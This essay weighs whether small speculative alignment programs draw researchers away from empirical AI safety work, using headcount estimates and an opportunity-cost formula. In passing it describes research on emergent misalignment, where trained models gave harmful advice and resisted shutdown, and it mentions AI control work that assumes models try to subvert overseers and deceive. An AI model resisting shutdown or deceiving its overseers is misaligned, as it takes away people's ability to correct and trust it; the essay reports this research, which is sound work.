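# Do speculative alignment programs draw researchers away from urgent AI safety work?

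## The research programs and the people who work on them

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their builders and users intend, even once the systems are more capable than the people supervising them. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and rewards rather than writing out their goals. Training can produce aims that differ from the intended ones, and people may not notice until the system meets a situation that testing did not cover. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also deals with people misusing AI and includes non-technical work in policy and advocacy.

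Most technical safety researchers run experiments on today's AI systems. A smaller group works on mathematics, neuroscience or formal methods, which may take many years to pay off, if they ever do. Critics say this work takes scarce researchers away from experiments that need them. Defenders answer that most of these researchers would not have run the experiments anyway. Both claims are about particular programs, which involve a small number of people.

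### Experiments on current systems

Empirical safety work, often called prosaic alignment, tries to make current AI systems safer through experiments, training methods and tests. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series, maps this work in detail, sorting about 800 papers and posts into some 70 research agendas. In the biggest agenda by headcount, which the review calls iterative alignment, engineers adjust a language model's outputs through further training until it behaves as they want. Other researchers attack models to see what they can be made to do (red-teaming), read the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers, or study the network's internal workings (interpretability). In AI control, researchers assume that a model is trying to subvert its overseers and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway.

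A typical result comes from the study of emergent misalignment. Researchers trained language models on one narrow antisocial task and found that the models could then also give harmful advice and resist being shut down, which they had not been trained to do. A researcher can propose an explanation for this and start testing it within a week. Being able to test ideas this quickly is much of the appeal of empirical work.

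According to Arb Research, iterative alignment assumes that language models might scale all the way to human-level AI, that progress will be smooth, and that a model will find it hard to deceive its trainers at the first attempt. Many speculative programs exist because their founders doubt one or more of these assumptions. Arb Research's review classifies work on brain-like AI, provable guarantees and self-modifying agents as aimed at the worst case, in which AI systems seek power and deceive from the outset. But it classifies AI control the same way, even though that work is thoroughly experimental. Pessimism about AI is therefore a poor way to tell the two camps apart, and a better way is to look at how soon researchers expect to use their results.

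### The speculative programs

A speculative program is a line of alignment research with a low chance of success, a large hoped-for payoff and little expected use in the next few years. Most of the programs critics have in mind fall into four groups.

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealized agents, meant to clarify what aligning a highly capable AI would require. Before designing such an AI, its researchers hope to prove which designs cannot work and what conditions any working design must meet. Those working on tiling agents study when an AI that rewrites itself would keep its original goals. Those working on natural abstractions study how minds form concepts and when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's. If an AI's concepts can be translated into human ones, a researcher might find the part of the AI that represents its objective and replace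 it with an objective stated in human concepts.

Mathematical theories of learning start from the training process. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a small group called CORAL, is pursuing a learning-theoretic agenda. She seeks a single theory that covers both humans and the AIs we would want, defines what it means for two such agents to be aligned, and yields formal requirements for a training procedure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, works on "heuristic explanations" of neural networks. It is trying to develop a method that predicts how a network behaves over a whole range of inputs, with a certificate that the prediction is at least as accurate as running the network on random samples. Random sampling will almost always miss a disastrous response that occurs once in a billion inputs.

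Researchers who take brain-based approaches study the human mind because it is the one kind of mind that sometimes does become kind and honest. Steven Byrnes, the best-known of them, thinks human social and moral instincts come partly from hardwired brain circuits. He wants to work out what those circuits do and then adapt some of them for future AI systems that learn in a roughly brain-like way.

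Formal verification replaces testing with proof. In the guaranteed-safe AI program, an AI system would deliver its output, such as code or a controller for a machine, with a quantitative guarantee that it meets a written safety specification, judged against a mathematical model of the world. Such a system might also block any action that isn't provably safe. But nobody knows how to write the specification or the world model for an AI that acts in the open world.

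It isn't always clear which programs count as speculative. Timaeus, a research group, uses ideas from singular learning theory, an abstract branch of statistics, to study how structure forms inside networks during training. Simplex looks for geometric patterns in the internal representations of trained language models. Both groups have theoretical ambitions, but they study real networks. Parts of formal verification also have a near-term use, since AI systems already write code that a proof checker can verify.

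### Opportunity cost, counterfactuals and fungibility

Suppose a mathematician spends a year on tiling agents. The opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative she gave up, which might be a year of testing language models. Her counterfactual is what she would have done if the program had not existed, which may not be the best alternative. She might have stayed in a mathematics department or gone to a hedge fund. Fungibility is how far she can switch from one kind of work to another without loss. If she would need eight months to learn to run machine-learning experiments, she is only partly fungible, and a funder who moves her for a year gets less than a full year of experiments.

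People on both sides tend to confuse a program's opportunity cost with whether it draws researchers away from other work. A program can have a high opportunity cost in theory because its members could do valuable experiments, but it takes nobody away from experiments if none of them would have chosen to do any.

### Counting the researchers

The most useful headcount comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. McAleese listed every technical safety organization he could find, with its founding year, a single research category and an estimate of its full-time-equivalent staff (two half-time people count as one). He counted 67 active organizations, with an estimated 604 staff in total. He estimated that about 500 more staff do non-technical safety work, which is outside this dispute.

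He then plotted the totals for each year since 2010 and fitted an exponential curve, which gave growth of 21% a year in technical staff. For a field of 604 people, that is about 127 new researchers a year. If the trend held, the field would have had about 730 people by September 2026.

McAleese does not separate speculative programs from others, so the grouping here is this report's own, and another reader could reasonably classify one or two entries differently. A narrow count of 14 people covers CORAL, the agent-foundations groups Dovetail Research and Orthogonal, ARC, Byrnes, and the one person he lists at ARIA, a British government agency that funds work on provable safety. A broad count of 34 people also includes Timaeus, Simplex, and the interdisciplinary groups PIBBSS and ACS. The table compares these figures with Arb Research's estimates for each agenda.

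| Program | Staff at listed organizations, September 2025 | Estimated staff by agenda, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Dovetail 5, Orthogonal 1 | Tiling agents 1–10; natural abstractions 1–10; no figure for the rest |
| Theories of learning | CORAL 2, ARC 4 | Learning-theoretic agenda 3; heuristic explanations 1–10 |
| Brain-based approaches | Byrnes 1 | Brain-like AI 1–5; human inductive biases 4 |
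| Provable guarantees | ARIA 1 | Guaranteed-safe AI 10–100 |
| **Narrow count** | **14** | |
| Borderline groups | Timaeus 8, PIBBSS 5, ACS 5, Simplex 2 | Not comparable |
| **Broad count** | **34** | |

On these figures, speculative programs employ between 2% and 6% of technical safety researchers. The AI company Anthropic, with 40 people in McAleese's list, and the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50, are each larger than the broad group. At its growth rate of 21% a year, the field adds 14 people in about six weeks and 34 in a little over three months. If all of these researchers switched to experiments tomorrow with no loss of productivity, empirical safety work would gain roughly what it already gains in about three months.

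Headcounts don't measure talent, so a critic could still argue that the 14 or the 34 include some unusually able people. But the count does rule out the claim that a large part of the field is proving theorems. That claim was closer to the truth when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the largest agent-foundations group McAleese lists, still ran its technical program, which he marks as closed in 2024.

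### How far to trust the numbers

The team sizes are McAleese's guesses. He told readers that he checked each organization's staff page, LinkedIn and its published work, then settled on an intuitive figure. For the large companies, he counted only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, not staff who do so occasionally. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with McAleese's figure of 30. Another found an organization listed twice, and McAleese said he would remove the duplicate. The rows now add up to 629 including closed groups, which matches his text, but the total printed below them is still 645.

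True growth may well have been faster than 21% a year, because the model assigns every organization its present size from the day it opened. It counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, for example, when the company had barely been founded. This inflates the early years and flattens the curve. McAleese's own estimates of about 300 technical researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of 26% a year, though part of that rise comes from a longer list of organizations. Arb Research put growth at around 20%. None of these rates changes the comparison much, since the field would add 34 people in about three months at any of them.

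The people missing from the list matter more. McAleese counts organizations, so he mostly leaves out university researchers outside the labs he names, people on individual grants, and independents. In a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of an older estimate of 400 people in the field, he said he suspected that academic safety work was growing faster than the new nonprofits. A commenter on the 2025 estimate noted that each revision had raised the figures for past years, as if McAleese kept finding people who had been at work all along, and inferred that he was probably undercounting the present field by 50–100%. McAleese agreed that he had added organizations. But he had also changed how he filled in the early years, which raises the past figures without implying that anyone is missing today. The commenter's range is therefore probably too high.

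An undercount of that size would put the field at roughly 900 to 1,200 people. The share in speculative work would stay the same if the missing researchers divide between programs as the listed ones do, but they may not. Academics who publish on alignment mostly do machine-learning experiments, so adding them would lower the share. Independent researchers probably lean towards theory, so adding them would raise it. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two of the main researchers in natural abstractions, are not listed in McAleese's table. McAleese also gives each organization only one category, which hides theorists at mostly empirical institutions. For example, he counts all 50 people at the AI Security Institute under evaluations, although Arb Research reports that five to ten researchers there work on a theoretical agenda. As a rough check, if the broad count missed half of all speculative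 researchers and the rest of McAleese's list was complete, the share would be about 11%.

The figures by agenda are consistent with this, except for guaranteed-safe AI. Without it, the estimates in the right-hand column add up to between 11 and 42 people, with some researchers counted more than once because they appear under several agendas. That total includes nothing for agent foundations outside its two branches. The estimate for guaranteed-safe AI is 10 to 100 people, compared with one in McAleese's table. Much of the gap probably comes from ARIA's grants for work at other institutions, which a row for the agency's own staff does not capture. The names under this agenda also include people whom McAleese counts elsewhere, such as the physicist Max Tegmark, whose group he files under interpretability, and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, which has ten people in his miscellaneous category.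 Moving LawZero alone into the broad count would raise it to 44, or about 7%.

These estimates deserve no more confidence than McAleese's. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, up from an hour in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), and used only public information. It asked about 50 researchers to check the draft, but the company AE Studio still found three of its papers listed under titles that did not exist.

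The two sources disagree most about how many people do empirical work. Arb Research assigns more than 500 people "in some sense" to iterative alignment alone, most of them on the teams at AI companies that turn a raw language model into a usable product. McAleese leaves out nearly all of those people and counts only 15 safety researchers at OpenAI. People can reasonably disagree about whether an engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions is doing safety research. If that work counts, the pool of empirical researchers is much larger, and the people in the right-hand column would be a modest minority even at the top of every range, which adds up to 142.

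## How the opportunity-cost argument works

A critic can accept that speculative programs are small and still object to them. If the 34 people in the broad count could be doing something far more useful, the field loses by it every year, however fast the rest of it grows. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. AI safety has too few researchers for the work it needs to do.
2. Experiments on current systems are urgent, and they are more likely than theory to make AI safer.
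3. The people in speculative programs could be doing those experiments.
4. So every person in a speculative program costs the field some empirical work.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. A mathematician who could run experiments might not choose to, and a team might not have room for her. Most of the dispute is about those two possibilities, but the premises also need scrutiny.

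Calling researchers scarce can only mean that one more researcher would add more than a comparable increase in something else, such as funding or supervision. More money gets more research done, and so do more people, so research is unlike a factory line, where the slowest machine limits output and extra capacity anywhere else is useless. People in the field disagree about whether researchers are scarce in this sense. Some think that a training program for newcomers could grow tenfold overnight without changing much, while a tenfold increase in the main funders' budgets would change a great deal.

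### Who has made the charge

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early version of the complaint in 2023, before he joined OpenAI. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, and complained that many of the 300 were doing "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models". He described ARC's research as an attempt to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs", and he doubted that abstract work on decision theory, like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, would solve it. His reason was that deep learning had advanced through experiments, often using crude tricks, and he expected alignment to advance the same way.

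Aschenbrenner wrote that he was glad all of this work was happening and that he wanted to recruit new people from the 100,000. He did not say that the theorists should change jobs, so he supports the first two premises but does not address the third. The research he praised most also involved a good deal of theory. He wanted people to think conceptually about which methods might still work on superhuman systems and then test those methods on the models they had, and a theorist might be quite useful for that.

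In a 2025 forum debate about whether long-horizon research is still worth doing if powerful AI is close, one critic made the full opportunity-cost argument. If only months or a few years remain, the critic argued, each hour spent on deep theory takes an hour away from aligning and monitoring current models, or from policy. The critic granted that a half-finished theory paper would give future AI researchers something to build on, but guessed that short timelines make such research ten times less useful. Counting the loss in hours assumes that the same person would otherwise have done that more urgent work, which is not certain.

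A critic could now cite *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) to support the claim that experiments are urgent and productive. It reports that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of their intended behavior. But alignment has not improved fast enough to match the higher stakes that come with greater capability, and problems such as adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave) remain unsolved. This is decent evidence that empirical methods work, but weaker evidence of how much one more empirical researcher would add, which is what the opportunity-cost argument depends on. Defenders of theory reply that most of the field's researchers already work on experiments, so the next one would do more good working on theory, which is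 neglected. Someone can accept this reply and still believe that empirical work has been far more valuable in total.

### The same charge against other targets

Other writers make the reverse complaint, that easy work draws researchers away from hard problems. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a postmortem from December 2024, blames selection effects. In its example, Alice and Bob are new researchers who have just finished computer science degrees. Alice takes up a hard conceptual problem that ARC posed, while Bob takes up something more tractable. The system favors whoever can show results, so over time the field fills with people doing easy work, whether or not it is the work that matters. The post concedes that, under this model, the easy work could still turn out to be the right work.

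*PSA*, a post from June 2026, warns that almost nobody is working directly on how to align a superintelligence. The exceptions it names are ARC, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independents. It says much of the rest of the field does indirect work such as capability evaluations, risk assessments, control and demonstrations. These are largely the activities that critics of speculative programs want to expand. One commenter saw no reason to exclude various other work on current models if DeepMind's research on debate (training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a judge) counts as alignment.

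One side thinks theoretical work draws researchers away from experiments, and the other thinks the reverse. Both use the same opportunity-cost reasoning but disagree about which kind of work is worth more. That disagreement can't be resolved by considering opportunity cost more carefully.

Critics of AI safety as a whole also use the argument. In the discussion under *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a commenter objected that AI safety may do harm on balance if it takes resources that would otherwise have gone to nuclear disarmament or better international relations. The reply was that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade justifies the spending, even after counting what the money could have done in the other 90% of cases. Almost any activity looks wasteful beside a sufficiently attractive alternative, so the argument depends on showing that the alternative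 would have happened.

Time spent on speculative research would sometimes have gone to urgent work instead, though few cases in this dispute are as clear as the following one. One researcher admitted that he had co-written a paper on the limits to value in a finite universe, which he found a lot of fun, while he was helping to introduce state legislation on laboratory accidents. He left readers to guess which had done more good. Since he was already doing both, an hour spent on the paper could easily have gone to the legislation.

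### People who could do either

The most useful version of the argument concerned interpretability, which is mostly empirical. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) argued that too many junior researchers were entering the area and that the opportunity cost could be huge, especially for people at the large AI companies. Charbel-Raphaël thought that other approaches could probably achieve the goals of interpretability better.

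His main example was deception. He expected that if DeepMind announced it had caught a model deceiving people, its researchers would have caught it mostly through ordinary prompting. He also wrote in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that conceptual advances were more urgent, and that thinking about deception had taught the field more than looking inside networks had. He therefore wanted more theory about deception and less interpretability research on it.

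In the discussion under the post, one participant argued that, because the field was short of money, people should compare the benefit of one more hour of each kind of research. A commenter replied that people "who could do either good interpretability or conceptual work" should choose the conceptual work, but that research effort can't be freely moved from one to the other. Interpretability gives quick feedback, has more settled methods and is much easier for someone trained in machine learning to enter. People also do poor work on problems that don't excite them, and they lose interest if they never feel they are making progress or aren't sure what problem they are solving. Telling an interpretability researcher to do conceptual work may therefore produce bad conceptual work.

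The condition limits the charge to people who are good at both theory and experiments. Suppose that 100 people can do good theory, 500 can do good experiments, and 20 can do both. An argument that experiments are more valuable is a reason for those 20 to choose experiments. It doesn't apply to the other 80 theorists, who would run experiments badly, even if every premise about urgency is true. The condition has to require good work because nearly anyone with a mathematics degree could learn to run some experiment on a language model.

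The opportunity-cost argument still applies to some extent to a theorist who can't run experiments, because a funder could spend the theorist's salary on someone who can. But it then becomes an objection to how funders spend money and no longer depends on the theorist's own abilities.

Another commenter rejected the choice between conceptual and empirical work, expecting the best conceptual work to come from people who follow experiments closely. When pressed, the commenter conceded that some good theorists never run an experiment, provided they absorb the main findings. If that is right, some people who seem lost to empirical work are already contributing to it.

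Other replies disputed the comparison of value. Richard Ngo told Charbel-Raphaël that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. He still agreed that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind asked what the better alternative was. He thought most other work on building aligned models should look just as bad by the post's standards. It is fair to ask for a better alternative in any opportunity-cost argument, and critics of speculative programs can answer only by naming the experiments that are going undone.

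Abram Demski, known for his work on agent foundations, was thinking of doing more interpretability and read the post to see whether it would dissuade him. It mostly didn't. He wrote that much of it came down to existing work being unimpressive, and that people could do better work. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* also disagrees with the post, while calling it largely good and well argued.

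Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed each of his claims. He still thought that too many junior researchers had gone into interpretability, and still could not name an interpretability technique that beat older methods at a practical task on a realistic model. He was pleased that several training programs had broadened their teaching. But he had become more optimistic about the area, largely because sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into more readable pieces, had worked much better than he expected. He also withdrew his claim that useful results would be too dangerous to publish. He had been one of the area's most thorough critics, so his change of view is a reason for caution about anyone's ranking of research areas, including those that put theory at the bottom.

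### Putting numbers on the cost

The gaps in the argument can be written as a formula:

**Cost in empirical researcher-years = N × m × s × a**

A researcher-year is one researcher working full time for one year. The four terms are:

- **N** is the number of people in speculative programs.
- **m** is the share of them who would otherwise do empirical safety work. If three out of ten would, m is 0.3.
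- **s** is how much they would produce compared with an established empirical researcher, after subtracting the time that colleagues spend supervising them.
- **a** is the share of that output that is additional. If a team has one vacancy and hires a former theorist instead of an equally good applicant who then leaves the field, the field gains nothing and a is 0. If the team creates a new post for her, a is 1.

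Critics who count one lost experimenter for every theorist are setting m, s and a to 1. With N at 34, the loss is 34 researcher-years each year. About 570 technical researchers work outside the speculative programs, so 34 more would increase that number by 6%. An argument based on headcount can't support a larger loss unless N is too low.

Suppose 40% of the 34 would otherwise have done empirical safety work, they would have been half as productive as established researchers, and half of what they produced would not have been done without them. These values are made up for the example.

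34 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.4 researcher-years

That is an increase of 0.6%. At the growth rate McAleese estimated, the field adds 3.4 people about every ten days.

None of the three discounts is extreme, but together they remove nine-tenths of the loss. Even with values that favor the critics, such as 0.8 for each of m, s and a, the field gets only about half of the 34 researcher-years. In that case most researchers would switch, most who switched would do well, and most of those would take a place without displacing anyone else. The table also includes a case that favors defenders.

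| Assumptions | m | s | a | Researcher-years gained | Increase in empirical staff | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone switches without loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 34 | 6% | 1 |
| Favorable to critics | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 17.4 | 3.1% | 0.51 |
| Worked example | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.6% | 0.10 |
| Favorable to defenders | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1% | 0.02 |

The last column shows how good speculative research has to be to justify itself. Let v be the value of one year of speculative research, measured in years of established empirical research. Closing all the programs gives up N × v and gains N × m × s × a. The programs are worth keeping if

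N × v > N × m × s × a, or simply v > m × s × a.

In the worked example, a year of speculative research is worth funding only if v exceeds 0.1, meaning that it does more than a tenth as much good as a year of empirical research. If a year of each had been equally valuable to begin with, the critic who thought that short timelines cut the value of long-horizon research by a factor of ten would put v at exactly 0.1, the break-even point.

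The break-even point does not depend on N, the number of speculative researchers. If the count missed half of them, the loss in the worked example would be 6.8 researcher-years rather than 3.4, but each person would be just as well or badly placed as before. A funder can use the size of the programs to judge how much the question matters, but needs m, s, a and v to decide it.

Since speculative programs are long shots, v can be split into the chance of success and the value of success. Suppose 34 people work for ten years, or 340 researcher-years, with a 1% chance of success. To break even in the worked example, success would have to be worth 3,400 years of empirical research, about what 570 people produce in six years. If everyone could switch to empirical research without loss, success would have to be worth 34,000 years, or about 60 years of those 570 people's output. Someone who thinks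 this work might lead to a solution to alignment could easily believe the first figure. The second is much harder to believe, and so is the first if the chance of success is really one in ten thousand.

The formula assigns no value to whatever people do outside empirical safety work, although a theorist who would otherwise have gone into AI policy might do a lot of good there, and one who would have helped a company build more powerful AI might do harm. It also leaves out money. If closing a program freed a grant that then paid an otherwise unfunded experimenter, the field would gain her work even if none of the theorists switched to empirical research.

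### Very unequal talent

Critics can reasonably object that this calculation treats researchers as interchangeable. A company with a hard technical problem picks its best people and supports them well, rather than assigning 10,000 average engineers to it. Some people in alignment talk as if the top 20 researchers made up most of the field's talent. If a few of those 20 are proving theorems, the loss to urgent safety work could be serious even though very few people are involved.

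The formula can account for this if m × s × a is calculated for each person and the results are added. Suppose 31 of the 34 match the worked example, so the field loses 0.1 researcher-years for each of them. The other three are exceptional, and each would produce as much as five established empirical researchers. Their m is still 0.4, but the additional share, a, changes because a team that hires one of them has usually turned away an ordinary candidate. If that happens half the time, the field gains five researcher-years and loses half a researcher-year on average, so a is 0.9.

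Empirical work then loses 0.4 × 5 × 0.9 = 1.8 researcher-years for each exceptional person, or 5.4 for all three. It loses another 3.1 for the remaining 31 people. The total is 8.5 researcher-years, or 1.5% of empirical staff, and the three exceptional people account for nearly two-thirds of it.

The critics are right that unequal talent raises the opportunity cost, in this case by two and a half times, but it is harder to show that the loss is large. To return the total to 34 researcher-years with the other assumptions unchanged, each of the three would have to be worth about 26 established empirical researchers. Some people may believe that about particular individuals, but it is a much stronger claim than saying that theorists are clever.

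Exceptional people are also likely to be better at the work they already do. In the example, the three would be ten times as productive in experiments as their fellow theorists. If they are also ten times as productive in theory, a year of their theory is worth 10v, and they should stay in theory as long as 10v is greater than 1.8. The break-even value of v is then 0.18, not far above the 0.1 that applies to everyone else. If they are exceptional only at experiments, v has to exceed 1.8 for them to stay, so they should almost certainly move. If they are exceptional only at theory, they would be ordinary experimenters, and they should stay as long as v exceeds 0.01.

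The argument depends on comparative advantage, which is how much better someone is at one kind of work than at the other. Overall talent doesn't determine this. Someone who has spent years becoming unusually good at proofs probably has a comparative advantage in theory. The critics' argument is strongest for people with broad ability who chose theory because they found it more interesting or met the right mentor at the right time.

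With only three people, m can't be treated as an average, because each of them either would have done empirical safety work or wouldn't. If each had a 40% chance of doing it, independently of the others, there is about a one in five chance that none of them would have, and in that case unequal talent adds nothing to the loss. A critic who relies on this argument has to identify the people and find out what they would have done.

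To act on it early, a funder would also have to spot such people in advance. In one forum exchange about the top 20, a participant estimated that someone needs about five years, and possibly ten, to show that they belong there, while funders usually give people a year or two. By then, the evidence that a theorist is exceptional would consist mostly of theoretical work.

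## What these researchers would do instead

David Manheim gave the main reply to the opportunity-cost argument in 2023, in a defense of mathematical safety research. He denied that everyone likely to contribute to mathematical safety was just as well suited to safety research on deep learning, though he granted that if they were, their skills might do more good there. He also denied that work on language models was very short of funding, which he granted would make theory a worse use of money.

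Manheim gave no evidence about the people involved. He also wasn't neutral, since he was arguing for more theory and thanked Vanessa Kosoy, who leads one of the programs, for her suggestions. His claim is still plausible, because someone who has spent ten years writing proofs has usually not spent them learning to train neural networks and work out why a run failed.

But the condition he rejected is much stronger than a critic needs. One likely contributor who is less suited to experiments would make it false. A mathematician who would be 60% as productive at experiments as an established empirical researcher isn't equally suited to both kinds of work, yet a critic could still reasonably want her to switch.

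### Could, would and should

People who give this reply often treat three claims as one: that theorists could not do empirical work well, that they would not choose it, and that nobody should ask them to. Each claim affects a different term in the cost formula, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that these researchers "could not" do empirical work is about ability, so it lowers s, a theorist's output relative to an established empirical researcher's. It is clearly truer of some programs than others. Ten of the 34 people in the broad count work at Timaeus or Simplex, which already study real networks, and the claim fits them much less well than it fits a logician who has never trained a model.

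"Would not" is a claim about choice, and it lowers m, the share who would otherwise do empirical safety work. An excellent programmer might refuse to run experiments on language models because she expects the danger to come from a different kind of AI. A young mathematician might be eager to do the most urgent work but write terrible code. Defenders need to know which kind of researcher they are describing.

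The claim that a researcher "should not" switch is about value. If a year of her theory does more good than a year of her experiments would, she should keep doing theory even if she is able and willing to switch. Defenders can support this claim only by arguing that v, the value of a year of speculative research, is high.

The distinction matters because a funder and a researcher face different decisions. A funder considering closing a program has to take people's preferences roughly as they are. If most of the staff would go back to mathematics departments, closing the program would produce few extra experiments. A researcher planning her own career can't treat "I would not choose it" as a given, because the choice is hers. She has to ask whether she would be good at experiments, whether she could stand doing them for years, and whether they matter more than her present work.

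### Where they might go

For the critics, the loss is greatest if these researchers would otherwise do empirical safety work. In the previous section's example, empirical work loses a quarter of a researcher-year for each theorist who would have switched to it, because the theorist would produce half as much as an established researcher and half of that output would be additional.

A theorist who would otherwise have returned to mathematics, physics or neuroscience is not being drawn away from empirical safety work. The program does take her away from her old field, but that field may lose less than one person's output. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, describes a study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran of what happened after 1992, when over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated and many settled in the United States. American mathematicians whose fields overlapped heavily with Soviet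 ones published about 0.13 fewer papers a year than those whose fields did not. Over 1992–2008 that came to 2.2 papers each, a third of the average American mathematician's output. When many people compete for academic posts and attention, a newcomer partly displaces others. A few dozen alignment theorists would have a far smaller effect than the Soviet émigrés, who were unusually productive, but a theorist who leaves a crowded field probably frees a place for someone else.

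If a researcher would otherwise work on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful, the program may deserve credit for keeping them away from that work. Industry has a strong pull. Dinlersoz and Goldschlag (2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. They found that the top 1% of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses data on 150,000 computer science researchers and finds a major shift of AI talent to the top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to one of those firms more strongly than it predicted a move to academia.

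That last result limits how much credit defenders can claim. A theorist who has published at AI conferences could plausibly have gone to a large AI company, but one who publishes only on logic or the brain is a less obvious recruit. It also makes retraining a little risky, since a theorist who learns to run machine-learning experiments gains skills that capabilities teams will pay for.

Defenders also have to subtract any help that the theory itself gives to capabilities. Manheim considers foundational research among the safety work least relevant to capabilities. A commenter who otherwise agreed with him was less sure. He had kept several ideas private for over a year because they came close to planning and search, which developers also use to build more capable systems. Another forum participant thought that some agent-foundations research might well advance capabilities, but still favored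 it as long as researchers didn't publish any large advance. The same participant believed that many people at AI companies who justify their capabilities work as partly helpful to alignment were doing more harm than good.

The remaining possibility is that the person would have worked in another field, such as finance, software or teaching. In that case, their joining a speculative program has almost no effect on empirical safety work, unless they would have donated enough to fund someone else's research.

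The table uses invented numbers for a group of ten theorists. The first row uses the same assumptions as the earlier worked example. A negative value means the alternative does harm.

| What they would otherwise do | People | Value of each person's year, in empirical researcher-years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical safety work | 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics, physics or neuroscience | 3 | 0 | 0 |
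| AI capabilities work | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Another career | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Group of ten** | **10** | | **0.5** |

If one person in the group would otherwise have gone into capabilities work, the group's loss to AI safety is half as large. If a year of that person's capabilities work would have done as much harm as a year of empirical safety work does good, there is no net loss.

The figure of −0.5 probably favors defenders too much, however, because AI companies can usually hire someone else. If a company would fill the post with an equally good candidate nine times out of ten, keeping one theorist out of it prevents only a tenth of the job's harm. For the figure to reach −0.5, the job would have to do enough harm in a year to cancel the good done by five empirical safety researchers. Some people in the field believe capabilities work is that harmful, and many don't. The same discount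 applies to moving a theorist into safety experiments, so critics can't object to it.

### Comparative advantage

Even a theorist who could run useful experiments may do more good by leaving them to someone else. For example, in a year, one researcher, Ada, might be able to produce 3 units of theory or 1 unit of experiment, while another, Ben, might be able to produce 2 units of theory or 4 of experiment.

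If Ada moves from theory to experiments, the field loses 3 units of theory and gains 1 of experiment. If Ben makes the same move, it loses 2 units of theory and gains 4 of experiment. Each unit of experiment gained by moving Ben therefore takes away only half a unit of theory, compared with 3 units for Ada. With Ada on theory and Ben on experiments, the field gets 3 units of theory and 4 of experiment. If they swap jobs, it gets only 2 of theory and 1 of experiment.

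This holds even if Ada isn't the best theorist. Suppose a third researcher, Cara, can produce 4 units of theory or 8 of experiment, which is more than Ada can produce of either. The field gives up 2 units of experiment for each unit of theory Cara produces, but only a third of a unit for each one Ada produces, so Ada has the comparative advantage in theory.

How much theory the field wants depends on what a unit of theory is worth compared with a unit of experiment. The next table gives the total value of Ada's and Ben's work, in units of experiment, for three possible values of a unit of theory.

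| Worth of one unit of theory | Both run experiments | Ada on theory, Ben on experiments | Both on theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **5** | 4.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | **7** | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | **15** |

If a unit of theory is worth 0.2 units of experiment, Ada's 3 units of theory are worth 0.6, less than the 1 unit of experiment she could produce instead. She should switch to experiments, even though she is three times as productive at theory as at experiments and Ben is four times as good at experiments as she is. The two options are equal for her when a unit of theory is worth one third of a unit of experiment. Ben should switch to theory only if a unit of it is worth more than 2 units of experiment.

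Comparative advantage therefore means that less is lost by leaving Ada where she is, but it doesn't show that her theory is worth having. If the theory were worthless, she would be most useful as an experimenter, even a mediocre one.

The break-even point also depends on who is deciding. Ada can choose to move, so one third is the right figure for her, provided that all her experimental work would be additional. A funder can close her program but can't choose what she does next. If there is a 40% chance that she would then take up empirical safety work, and only half of her output there would be additional, closing the program gains 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2 units of experiment and loses 3 units of theory. The funder should keep the program as long as a unit of theory is worth more than a fifteenth of a unit of experiment. If it is worth between a fifteenth and a third of a unit, Ada should leave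 theory, but the funder should not close the program.

Manheim argues that theory is valuable because many machine-learning safety projects investigate problems that foundational researchers identified years earlier. When commenters pressed him for examples, he said that much of interpretability responds to earlier worries about AI deception. He also said that research on goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system pursues the wrong goal in new situations, grew out of work on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people optimize for it. One commenter objected that the early work on both was conceptual and not really mathematical. Manheim replied that researchers had called it mathematical AI safety at the time.

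The commenter had a point. If the useful part was careful thinking about how AI might go wrong, someone who does empirical work might have done it too, and Ada's skill at proofs would matter less. Manheim's examples support giving some people time to think well ahead of current systems, but they are weak evidence for paying a specialist in proofs to do it.

### What scientists will give up for the work they want

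"Would not" is partly a claim about preferences, and economists have studied how much scientists care about the kind of work they do. The best-known study, Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), examines whether scientists accept lower pay for jobs that let them take part in open science, by publishing or continuing their own research.

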